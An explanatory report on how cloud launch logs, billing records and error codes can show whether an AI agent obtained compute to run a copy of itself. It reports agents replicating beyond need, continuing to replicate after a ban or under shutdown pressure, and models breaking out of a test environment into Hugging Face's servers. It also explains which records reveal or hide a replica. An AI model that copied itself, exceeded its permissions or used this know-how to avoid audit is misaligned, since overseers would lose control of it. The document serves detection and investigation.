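# Cloud launch, account and billing records as evidence that an AI agent obtained compute for a copy of itself

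## How a rented machine could come to host a copy of an AI agent

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud own data centres and rent out the machines in them by the second or the hour. Customers usually rent a virtual machine, commonly called an instance, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one.

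An AI agent is a language model with a program around it that lets it run commands, browse the web and use accounts. Customers rent instances by sending the provider a request over the internet, so an agent that can run commands can in principle rent one too and put a copy of itself there. A working copy on another machine is called a replica. Researchers call this possibility autonomous replication and adaptation. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control.

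Renting a machine produces sign-up details, log entries and charges. These records help in checking a claim that an agent copied itself to a rented machine, because the provider's systems, rather than the agent, wrote much of them. An agent's own account is weaker evidence. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers worked with and attacked agents that had email, files and a command line. Some of the agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports.

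### The parts of an agent and what a copy needs

An agent's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, are by far its largest part. The file does nothing until a program called an inference server loads it into memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU). The server then takes in text and returns the model's output. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the security lab Palisade Research of whether agents could copy themselves between machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gives the size of the weight file in those tests as about 119 gigabytes.

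The scaffold is the program, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent; many papers call the program a harness. It sends the model a task, runs each command the model writes in reply and feeds back the result until the task ends. A scaffold can be tiny. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. A small set of text files defines such an agent, and a public framework passes those files to a language model.

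Agents also hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let anyone who has them act in an account. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports a warning from the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly that when OpenClaw users leave the agent's control page open to the internet, a stranger can read its configuration file, including every credential the agent uses. Copying that file to a new machine would give a replica the original's access. Without the file, a replica might still answer questions but be unable to open a mailbox or rent anything else.

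The machine a replica needs depends on whether the replica includes the model's weights. If it does, it needs an instance with enough memory to hold them (for a large model, one or more data-centre GPUs), disk space for the file and an inference server. A scaffold alone can run on a small, cheap instance with no GPU, provided that it has an internet connection and a credential for a model hosted by a company. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes this dependence on outside resources as the tradeoff for being so easy to copy. Because a scaffold-only replica needs no GPU, an investigator who searches a bill only for GPU charges will miss it.

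Agents built on Claude or GPT cannot read their models' weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI run the models on their own servers and the agents reach them through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* explains that Palisade's researchers therefore had these agents install the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. The agents set up a working Qwen, which is evidence of skill at the task but does not establish whether they could have moved their own models.

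### An ordinary rental and the records it leaves

To open an account, a new customer gives an email address, a name and usually a phone number. They add a payment method, most often a card, which the provider or its payment processor commonly tests with a small temporary charge. The provider may then check the customer's identity, either lightly, by sending a code to the phone, or more strictly, by asking for an official document.

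The account password lets a customer log in to the provider's website. To send requests from a program, the customer needs a separate credential, typically an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret that the program uses to sign each request. The provider also sets a quota on how much of each resource an account may use. A new account's quota for GPU machines is often very low or zero, and a customer who wants more has to apply and wait for a decision.

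The next step is to request the instance itself. The request specifies a type of machine, a region, a disk image containing the operating system and, usually, the key that will give the renter access. The provider checks whether the credential permits the request, whether the quota allows it and whether a machine of that type is free. The request can fail any of these checks. If it succeeds, the provider allocates the machine, gives it an identifier, starts it and begins charging for it. Requesting a machine and having it allocated is called provisioning.

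The customer does the rest of the setup inside the instance. They connect, usually over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant computer, and install an inference server and the driver software that lets it use the GPU. They download the weights from a public hub such as Hugging Face or copy them from another machine. Then they start the server, wait for it to load the weights into memory, and send it a test question.

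The table below refers to audit logs and line items. An audit log is the provider's record of requests made in a customer's account; AWS calls its version CloudTrail. A line item is one row of a bill that lists a resource, a period, an amount used and a charge.

| Step | Record it usually leaves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Contact details; time and internet address of the sign-up | Provider |
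| Add payment | Card authorisation | Provider, payment processor, card-issuing bank |
| Pass identity checks | Result of the phone or document check | Provider, or a firm that does its checking |
| Receive a credential | Audit-log entry for the new key | Provider; the customer can read it |
| Meet the quota | Application for an increase, and the decision | Provider and customer |
| Request an instance | Audit-log entry, instance identifier, later a line item | Provider; the customer can read them |
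| Connect | Login log on the instance's disk | Customer |
| Install an inference server | Installation log and command history on the same disk; download log | Customer; the site that hosts the software |
| Load the weights | The inference server's own log; download log | Customer; the model hub |

Once the machine is running, most of the evidence is on a disk that the customer controls and can erase. The provider typically still measures processor load and network traffic from outside the machine, but measuring GPU use often requires the customer to install a monitoring program. Providers can also log network connections in more detail if the customer has turned that on. The large clouds generally charge for outgoing data but not incoming data, so even a 119-gigabyte download may not appear as a separate item on the bill.

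The AI developer may also hold records, separate from those of the rental. If the original agent reaches its model through an API, the developer can keep the prompts and replies, including the reply in which the model wrote the command to rent a machine. The developer's logs are doubly useful for a scaffold-only replica, because it has to send its requests to the same kind of service, and those requests will arrive from the new machine's internet address. A replica that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't send requests to the developer.

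An agent does not have to go through all nine steps. A company that uses an agent for programming may give it a cloud account, with a key, a card on file and a generous quota, that employees set up long before. The records of the first five steps then show what those employees did, and the agent's part begins with the request for the instance. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers how an OpenClaw-like agent might pay for a host and mentions free tiers, a card the user has supplied and a payment account that is already logged in. None of these requires the agent to open a bank account or pass for a human.

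### Why the question arises now

Controlled tests in 2026 produced working copies of AI agents. In tests by Air and colleagues, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and started replicas on them. Zhou and Freeman, who were interested in cheap household devices, found that GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* noted that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Neither study required an agent to rent a machine and keep paying for it.

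Researchers see lasting access to servers, and the money for them, as important remaining obstacles outside the laboratory, according to late-2026 reporting by TechCrunch that the Albanian news site Albeu summarised. Renting a server usually requires a means of payment and in some cases proof of identity, and both are hard for an agent to get without human help. The same reporting quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, who thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an environment already built to run powerful models. In an AI company's own cluster, for example, a copy might need no new account or payment card, and no outside provider would bill for it separately.

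Others expect that an agent's compute could be paid for in several ways. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with technology risks, describes an AI system on an outside provider's GPUs that nobody switches off, either because it pays its own way or because the people paying do not know it is there. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, imagine a model that defrauds people of compute credits. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, sketches an agent that earns money from online work such as poster design, covers its running costs and launches more copies of itself through the cloud. An investigator could look for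 the account and source of funds that a self-supporting agent must have, while an agent running on somebody else's money would appear as an unexplained charge in an otherwise normal account.

So far these remain scenarios. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, but *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional commentary, observes that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. Some are also sceptical of the threat itself. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents it as less novel than it seems, and Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present, given the resources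 it would need. Watkins's objection is a good one against copies that carry a frontier model's weights, but it has little force when the copy is a handful of text files that rely on a model running elsewhere.

### A running machine and a running model

An audit log can record that an account launched a GPU instance at 14:02, and a bill can record ten hours of use. Both would look the same if the instance had spent those hours rendering video, training an unrelated model or sitting idle with an empty disk. Provider records describe machines and requests, so they do not show that anyone loaded a model on the machine or that the model produced any output.

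Renting a machine does not guarantee a working copy of the model. The GPU may have too little memory, the driver may not match the server software, or the download may break off. Zhou and Freeman had a small model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) try to get inference running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Palisade's tests therefore sent each replica a request to check whether it responded, which nobody can do afterwards from a bill.

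Provider records are better at ruling out a replica than at confirming one. A 119-gigabyte file takes about 16 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and about a minute and a half at ten. An instance that had only the slower connection and ran for five minutes could not have downloaded that file and served the model. This reasoning fails if the weights were already on the machine's starting disk image, so investigators also need to check the image named in the launch request. A ten-hour run shows only that the instance had enough time to download and serve the model.

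In some arrangements, somebody other than the renter can see the model answer. Some clouds offer hosted models as a service, and the provider can log calls to them. With a scaffold-only replica, the company that runs the model likewise has the questions and answers. If a replica runs its own weights on a plain rented instance, evidence that it answered has to come from the machine, a copy of its disk or someone who exchanged messages with it. An agent could request and control a large enough machine for long enough, in order to run a copy of itself, and still never have a working replica on it.

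## What it means to have obtained the compute

People say that an AI "got hold of a server" about very different events, from an agent writing out a plan to rent one to a copy of the agent answering questions on one. The claim is easier to check in a stricter form. An agent has obtained compute for a replica when six conditions hold:

1. Allocation: a cloud provider allocated a machine.
2. Capacity: the machine could hold the replica.
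3. Duration: the machine lasted long enough for someone to install the replica and run it.
4. Authorship: the agent's own action caused the allocation.
5. Control: the agent could use the machine.
6. Purpose: the machine was for a copy of the agent.

None of the six requires that the replica ever ran.

The conclusion depends on all six premises in the list, so it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. If an investigator were 90 per cent sure of each premise, and the six were independent, the conclusion would be only 53 per cent likely (0.9⁶). The real figure would usually be higher because the premises are linked. For example, a machine that nobody allocated cannot have lasted an hour. Even so, excellent evidence of a launch does not make up for a guess about what the machine was for.

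### How each condition can fail

Suppose an agent can use a company's cloud account and has 122 gigabytes (GB) of weights to copy. It sends a correct request with a valid key, but the provider replies that it has no machine of that type free. Allocation has failed, although the agent did everything it needed to. The conditions that the machine lasts and that the agent controls it also fail, because there is no machine.

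An agent can rent a machine and still not meet the capacity or duration condition. If the only GPU has 80 GB of memory, the agent may keep the machine for a week and still not have enough memory to load the model. If the agent chooses a spot instance, which is a spare machine that the provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice, the provider may reclaim it while the weights are still downloading.

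An agent doesn't control a machine if the launch request names a login key that the agent doesn't have. The machine runs and incurs charges, but the agent can't log in. However, an agent can also control a machine without logging in. A launch request can include a startup script, a list of commands that the machine runs when it first boots, and an agent could use the script to install a replica without ever connecting.

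The authorship condition is not met when an engineer launches the machine and gives the agent the login. In many laboratory tests of self-replication, the researchers also supply the destination. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, ranging from copying a file within a folder to copying the agent's code into a neighbouring container (an isolated environment for running a program). The models passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The researchers had already started the neighbouring container, and they excluded acquiring compute and the money for it from the benchmark because financial access is hard to simulate. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model can rent compute.

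It can be less clear who caused a launch when an agent acts indirectly. The agent might edit a configuration file that an automated system later applies, or raise the load on a service until a scaling rule triggers the launch of another machine. A reasonable test is whether the provider would have allocated the machine if the agent had done nothing. By that test, the agent caused both launches, even though the launch request carries another program's credential. An agent that persuades an employee to launch a machine also meets the test, but an accurate account should include that a person made the decision.

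The purpose requirement isn't met when an agent rents a suitable GPU machine to train a model for its user. To judge purpose, an investigator can look at the agent's instructions, what it wrote before the launch and what it installed afterwards, without deciding whether a language model can want anything. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses the word "quasi-goals" to leave that question aside. Timing also matters, because an agent might rent the machine on Monday for its user's training job and put a copy of itself there on Thursday. It would then have used the machine for a copy without having obtained it for that purpose, but Monday's launch record would look the same if it had planned the copy from the start.

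### From a plan to a machine in use

Descriptions of what an agent did often fail to distinguish five things that can happen separately. An agent plans to rent a machine when it writes that it will do so. It attempts to rent one when it sends the provider a request. It has permission if its credential allows the request, and a dry run tests only this. The provider allocates a machine when it assigns one to the account and returns an identifier. Use begins when the agent's commands run on that machine.

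These do not always come in order. A key may carry permission to launch large GPU machines for years without any agent trying to launch one, and an agent may launch one without writing a plan first. The difference matters most in test reports. The statement "The model tried to copy itself to a cloud server" is true even if the provider immediately refused the agent's request and the agent obtained no compute.

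### Whether the machine could hold the replica

Capacity is the condition that an investigator can check with arithmetic. For a replica that carries its own weights, the sum is:

memory needed = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

Developers commonly release weights at 2 bytes per parameter. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB for its weights, which leaves 26 GB free on an 80 GB GPU. A model with 122 billion parameters needs about 122 GB even at 1 byte per parameter, so it does not fit on a single GPU of that size.

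The key-value cache takes up most of the working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far, so that the model need not compute them again. In a standard design, each token takes 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number. An illustrative model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers needs 262,144 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens would need about 26 GB, which is all the memory that the 27-billion-parameter model left free. Agents build up long histories of commands and results, so a machine that can load a model and answer a short question may still be too small for the agent's usual work. Many newer designs shrink the cache, so an investigator needs the particular model's specifications to calculate its size.

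Quantisation reduces the memory needed for a model's weights by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the 122-billion-parameter model needs about 61 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors stored with the weights, so it now fits on the 80 GB GPU. Quantisation also loses some accuracy, often a small amount at 1 byte per parameter and more as the precision falls. A quantised copy is still a replica for most purposes, but it may be somewhat worse than the original at the same tasks.

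| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 2 | 244 GB | 4 |
| 122 billion | 1 | 122 GB | 2 |
| 122 billion | 0.5 | 61 GB | 1 |
| 500 billion | 2 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 500 billion | 0.5 | 250 GB | 4 |

*Personality Self-Replicators* also estimates 1,000 GB for a model of 500 billion parameters. Cloud providers commonly sell machines with up to eight such GPUs, so at 2 bytes per parameter this model would need two machines working together. Inference servers can split a model across machines by giving each GPU some of the layers or a slice of every layer. GPUs inside one machine usually exchange data over fast links, but separate machines depend on the network between them, and a poor connection can slow the model down badly.

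An investigator who checks each instance alone could wrongly rule out a replica. For example, a machine with one 80 GB GPU doesn't have enough GPU memory for a 122 GB model, but two such machines together do. The investigator should therefore add up the GPU memory of all the instances that were running at the same time and could reach one another.

A model can also run partly or wholly from a computer's ordinary memory, even without a GPU, though usually much more slowly. A machine with too little GPU memory is therefore unlikely to run a useful copy, but it might still run a slow one. Calculating how much memory a model needs also requires its number of parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models, so investigators can only estimate the memory a suspected copy of one would need.

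### A copy without its weights

The memory calculation hardly matters if the replica copies only the scaffold. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at about 50 kilobytes. Even with a megabyte of accumulated notes and history, the agent could upload everything over a slow home connection in about a second.

The post gives the example of an imagined user, Alice, who tells her agent BobClaw to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her credentials to create a small server, downloads the public OpenClaw program, copies its own files across and starts the new agent. This meets all six conditions: the provider allocates a server, the server is big enough, it stays up, BobClaw's request causes the allocation, BobClaw can use the server, and the server is for a copy. BobClaw also does what Alice asked,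 so meeting the conditions is not evidence of misbehaviour.

For a replica that calls its model through an API key, capacity and duration matter for the key as well as the server. The key needs enough credit or quota, and a server that runs for a month is useless to the replica if the key stops working on the first day. Most of the replica's consumption will appear in the key's usage logs, not on the cloud provider's bill.

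The post also points out that an agent like this can switch to another model or another company if a company cuts it off. Switching would help a replica survive, but the agent would then have the same files and run on a different model.

### A different model on the rented machine

Some agents cannot access their own weights, so they have to use a different model. In Palisade's tests, for example, the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen. The extent to which the result is a copy of the agent depends on what else the agent moves.

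| What goes to the new machine | What the machine must hold | Is it a replica? |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights and the scaffold | The full weights and working memory | Yes |
| The scaffold, calling the original's model over the internet | A small program and some text files | Yes |
| The scaffold, with a different model | The other model's weights, unless a company hosts it | In part |
| A different model and no scaffold | The other model's weights | No |

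A scaffold with a different model keeps the original's instructions, notes and credentials, and could carry on the same task from the same accounts. Its abilities may be quite different, though. If the new model is weaker, it may be unable to repeat the copying, and the chain would stop after one step. A different model with no scaffold is not an agent, because it only responds to the queries it receives.

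In that last case, the purpose condition is not strictly met, because the machine was for another model. The other five conditions can still be met, and the launch log and bill would look the same as for a true copy of that size. A report should therefore name the model that ended up on the machine and use that model's size in the capacity calculation.

### Permission to add copies

Companies sometimes want an agent to copy itself. An agent that runs as an online service may be allowed to add copies when traffic rises, which becomes a problem if it adds too many. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 agents in this situation, counting three models twice because each ran with and without extended reasoning.

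Each agent ran on a cluster, a group of machines managed by Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs programs according to entries called deployments, each of which specifies how many copies of a program to keep running. The agent could change that number or create a new deployment. Each agent had ten trials in each of two settings.

In the load setting, simulated response times rose from 50 to 150 milliseconds, and the agent had to bring the service back to a healthy state. Increasing the number of copies from one to three was enough to do this. The instruction did not mention copying or set a maximum number of copies. In the termination setting, an automated process kept reducing the number of copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the same deployment helped only briefly, so the agent had to create a separate deployment.

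Zhang and colleagues recorded whether an agent checked its status, formed an intention to act, replicated and completed the task. They also measured an overuse rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent created more replicas than it needed, and an aggregate overuse count, which adds up replicas over the ten trials. Their risk score is the replication rate multiplied by the average of the overuse rate and the count, with the count rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the load setting, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but Qwen scored 1.00 and Claude scored 0.05.

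| Agent | Load: replicated | Load: overuse rate | Load: new replicas in ten trials | Termination: replicated | Termination: moved to a new deployment | Termination: overuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 66 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 23 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
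| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 20 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the load setting, two new replicas per trial would have been enough, or twenty over ten trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two each time. GPT-4o overshot in only one trial, but at least 20 of its 38 replicas must have come from that trial, since the other nine could have produced at most 18 without overshooting. A model can therefore have a low rate of overshooting and still create far too many replicas in a single trial. The table leaves out the counts for the termination setting because they seem to follow another definition. Qwen-2.5-72b has a count of zero there, even though it replicated in eight trials.

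The headline finding is that more than half the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Of the 21 agents, 14 overshot in at least half the trials of at least one of the two settings, but only seven did so under load and eight under termination. Each agent also had only ten trials. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning before acting reduces overuse. For Qwen3-8b under load, the rate was 50 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without, but that is a difference of only two trials. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

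In a variation on the load setting that bears more directly on permission, the researchers told four of the agents that they were not permitted to consume cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini went from replicating in nine of ten trials to two. Qwen3-32b without reasoning still replicated in nine. The paper's discussion says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial and made 20 new replicas, as it had before the ban. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini replicated in three trials instead of two, which is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that survival pressure can override a restriction.

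Which of the six conditions these agents meet depends on the cluster. Raising the number of copies in a deployment usually starts the new ones on machines the company already rents. The agent then uses a larger share of the cluster, but no provider allocates anything, so the allocation condition is not met and the bill may not change. If the cluster is full and has a rule to rent more machines automatically, the same command causes the provider to allocate them, and the authorship condition is met because the rule involves no discretion. If the cluster is full and has no such rule, the copies wait and never start. Zhang and colleagues define a replica as complete and functional, but under load an agent passed their replication milestone by running the command that raised the number, which is closer to a successful request than to a machine in use.

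It is also unclear how many of the replicas carried weights. According to the paper, agents with open models copied their weights and had four 80 GB GPUs for each replica, while agents with closed models copied only the scaffold. But DeepSeek-V3, one of the open models, has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB even at half a byte each, more than the 320 GB those GPUs provide. In a command log for Qwen3-32b, another open model, the new replicas start from a disk image with "api-mode" in its name. Some of the open-model agents may therefore have copied only the scaffold too. An investigator would see a large difference, because eight replicas with four GPUs each would occupy 32 GPUs, while eight scaffolds might fit on a few ordinary machines.

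All six conditions can hold for a copy the service didn't need, such as the tenth, as well as for one it did, such as the third. Whether the agent exceeded its authority is a separate question that depends on the limit its operators set. An agent that makes ten copies after being told to do whatever restores the service has been wasteful. Claude Sonnet 4 made only two copies per trial, but this was a clearer breach because it made them after a ban on using cluster resources.

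### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

In the termination setting, Zhang and colleagues count starting a new deployment as an "escape", even though the copy stays in the same cluster under the same operators. Sourbut uses the word for something much larger. He divides rogue AI activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He thinks people who use one phrase for all four talk past each other and may overreact to some dangers while neglecting others. He says AI systems have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical but may be close.

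Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery. Sourbut's running example is the attack on Hugging Face, which also involved breaking out. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*, OpenAI was testing its models in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then uploaded a dataset that Hugging Face's systems processed automatically, and used it to collect login details and get into internal servers.

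The models got a network connection by breaking out and some control over somebody else's machines by breaking in. Neither step required a provider to allocate a machine at an agent's request. The models were also looking for answers to the test they had been set, not for somewhere to run a copy of themselves. A full escape would presumably require a replica running somewhere its developer could not switch it off, which could be a rented machine. BobClaw's overnight copy meets all six conditions even though it involved no breaking in or out and Alice can delete the server in the morning.

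## Launch records in provider audit logs

Of the six conditions, allocation is usually the easiest to check, because the provider logs each request to launch a machine. AWS calls its rented virtual machines EC2 instances and launches them with a request called RunInstances. According to AWS, its audit log, CloudTrail, captures every call to EC2, including calls made through the AWS website. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, lists RunInstances as an event to look for when someone may be misusing an account to run machines.

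A CloudTrail entry records one request and AWS's reply. It is good evidence of what someone asked for and whether AWS accepted the request, but AWS normally replies before the machine has finished starting.

### One record, field by field

AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two*, a documentation page about encrypted disks, includes a complete RunInstances record from 2014. CloudTrail has added fields since then, but a record still consists mainly of the request details and a response listing what AWS allocated.

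| Field | Value in the example | Meaning | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 5 November 2014, 21:35:27 UTC | When AWS completed the request | Duration |
| `awsRegion` | us-west-2 | The group of data centres that received the request | Allocation |
| `instanceType` | m3.medium | The type of machine | Capacity |
| `minCount`, `maxCount` | 1 and 1 | The fewest and the most machines the caller would accept | Capacity |
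| `blockDeviceMapping` | Two disks of 8 GB | Storage attached at launch | Capacity |
| `imageId` | ami-b66ed3de | The disk image the machine starts from | Purpose |
| `groupSet` | sg-98b6e0f2 | The firewall rules | Control |
| `subnetId` | Absent | The part of the customer's network the machine joins | Control |
| `keyName` | Absent | The login key | Control |
| `userData` | Absent | The startup script | Control and purpose |
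| `instanceId` (response) | i-81e2f56c | The machine AWS allocated | Allocation |
| `instanceState` (response) | pending | The machine's state when AWS replied | Allocation and duration |
| `errorCode` | Absent | Why AWS refused the request | Allocation |

The instance identifier is the most important value in the record because the caller can't choose it and AWS returns one only when it accepts the launch. The missing error code is consistent with an accepted launch, since AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines that field as the error a request returned, if there was one. Later log entries and detailed bills can carry the same identifier, so an investigator can use it to connect the launch to later activity and charges. AWS's *How do I find out which user launched an EC2 instance in my account?* describes the reverse search, from an instance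 someone has noticed back to the RunInstances event that recorded its launch.

The record gives the machine's type but not its memory, so the investigator has to look the type up. An m3.medium has one virtual processor, 3.75 GB of memory and no GPU. It could run a scaffold that calls a model over the internet, but not a large model itself. The two disks hold 16 GB between them, far too little for the 119 GB weight file in Palisade's tests. However, a customer can attach more storage later, or stop the machine and change its type, without producing a second RunInstances event. The disk settings can also help an investigator find evidence, because they show which disks outlast the machine. In the example, AWS deletes the first disk when the machine terminates but keeps the second.

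According to AWS's *RunInstances* reference page, AWS launches no machines if it cannot supply the minimum number requested, and otherwise launches as many as it can up to the maximum. A request for between one and eight GPU machines might therefore produce three, and an investigator who reads only the request would overestimate the memory available to a replica. The response lists an identifier for each machine launched, so counting each identifier once gives the right number, even when a program repeats a request after a network failure.

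A caller can also use a launch template, which is a saved set of launch settings. The request may then omit the type and image, but the response should still contain them.

CloudTrail's event history covers one region at a time, so an investigator who searches only the region a company normally uses could miss a launch in another. In AWS's example, the request went to us-west-2, in Oregon, but the response places the machine in us-east-1a, in Virginia. This is presumably an error in the documentation, but an investigator would need to explain the same mismatch in a real record. CloudTrail also does not keep events in order. On the same page, an entry from 21:35:35 comes before one from 21:35:32, so the first step is to sort the records by `eventTime`.

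### Login keys, networks and startup scripts

If a launch request names no login key, nobody can connect to the instance unless its disk image allows another way in. AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* shows that when a customer has AWS create a key, the log keeps the key's name and fingerprint but leaves out the key itself. An investigator who finds a key file among an agent's files can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. If they match, and the launch request names that key, the agent had the means to log in.

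Ordinary SSH connections do not appear in CloudTrail. One exception is EC2 Instance Connect, a service that sends a login key to a machine when somebody wants to connect. AWS's example of the resulting entry includes the user, the machine and the public key. Such an entry is better evidence of control than the launch record, although it shows only that someone sent a key, not what they did once connected.

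The subnet and firewall rules affect whether the machine can reach the internet and whether anyone outside can reach the machine. A scaffold-only replica needs to reach the internet. If the caller omits these settings, as the example does with the subnet, AWS uses the account's defaults.

An investigator can learn little from a launch record about what the machine was for. The disk image may help. A public image with an inference server already installed suggests that the machine was meant to run a model, but doesn't show which one. If the image is private, the investigator needs to find out who made it and whether it contains weights. Callers can also attach names and other labels to a machine, but they can write anything in them.

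CloudTrail logs omit the startup script, which would be the best evidence of purpose because it may contain the commands that install a replica. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, AWS does not pass the script's contents to CloudTrail, and the log shows the marker "sensitiveDataRemoved" instead. The question was about changing an existing machine rather than launching one, but AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, an account of attacks that began in November 2025, shows the same marker in place of a launch template's script.

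The log may therefore show an investigator that an instance had a script, but not what the script did. The script may survive elsewhere. While the instance exists, an authorised user of the account can retrieve its script from AWS, and a launch template keeps a copy until somebody deletes the template. The instance's disk often holds a copy too.

### How refusals and successes appear

When AWS refuses a launch, the log entry contains the same kind of request as the entry for a successful launch, but with an error code and usually an empty response. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists the codes.

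| What happened | Error code | Machine allocated? |
|---|---|---|
| The credential did not permit the launch | `UnauthorizedOperation` | No |
| A dry run, and the credential permitted the launch | `DryRunOperation` | No |
| A dry run, and the credential did not permit it | `UnauthorizedOperation` | No |
| The account had reached its quota | `VcpuLimitExceeded` or `InstanceLimitExceeded` | No |
| AWS had no suitable machine free | `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` | No |
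| AWS was still verifying the account | `PendingVerification` | No |
| AWS accepted the launch | None | Yes, with an identifier in the response |

AWS sometimes adds a prefix to an error code, as in `Client.UnauthorizedOperation`, so searching for the part after the dot is safer. Some AWS services also put error details in the response rather than in a separate field. An instance identifier is therefore better evidence that a launch succeeded than a missing error code.

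An `UnauthorizedOperation` error means the agent's credential did not permit the launch. `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` is a server error, which AWS attributes to a problem on its own side, and the same request might have succeeded an hour later. The agent got no machine in either case, but a safety team would have more reason to worry about the second.

A dry run always returns an error, even when the caller has permission to launch. AWS's *RunInstances* reference page describes the dry run as a check of permissions only, while its page of error codes adds that the request "would have succeeded". That is too strong, because a caller with permission may still find that no machine is free. When the caller lacks permission, a dry run and a real launch return the same error code, so an investigator also needs to check the request's parameters for the dry-run flag.

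Attackers use dry runs to prepare. In the campaign that began in November 2025, attackers used stolen credentials to look up how many machines each account could launch, then sent several RunInstances requests with the dry-run flag on. AWS recommends that organisations that rarely use dry runs consider treating them as an early warning. Dry runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a careful engineer, or an agent told to check before spending money, would make the same requests.

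A real attempt can also fail. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a break-in to an AWS account. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the attackers tried and failed to launch a P5, a powerful type of GPU instance, under the name "stevan-gpu-monster". The name suggests that they wanted GPU compute, but the failed request is not evidence that they obtained it, whatever else they managed to launch in the account.

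The number of RunInstances events in a log does not show how many machines AWS allocated. If an agent wants a GPU instance and none is free, it might try five instance types in each of ten regions and go through the whole list four times. The log would then contain 200 RunInstances events, each with an error code, and AWS would have allocated nothing. These retries would not be unusual, because AWS advises waiting or trying another instance type after a capacity error. A single event with a maximum count of 100, however, can account for a hundred machines.

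### From pending to terminated

A successful launch record shows the instance only in the pending state, and AWS says an instance is ready for use only once it is running. CloudTrail mostly records requests, and the change from pending to running happens without one, so an investigator usually needs other evidence that the instance reached the running state.

A launch record can look like a success even when the machine never became usable. AWS's troubleshooting advice covers the case of an instance that terminated because the account had reached its limit on disk storage. AWS keeps the reason for the termination with its description of the instance.

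The request that shut a machine down is often the best sign that it ran. In AWS's example of a TerminateInstances record, the response gives the machine's previous state as running and its new state as shutting-down. The record for StopInstances, which switches a machine off without deleting it, also gives the previous state. An investigator who finds either record can be more confident that the earlier launch produced a running machine.

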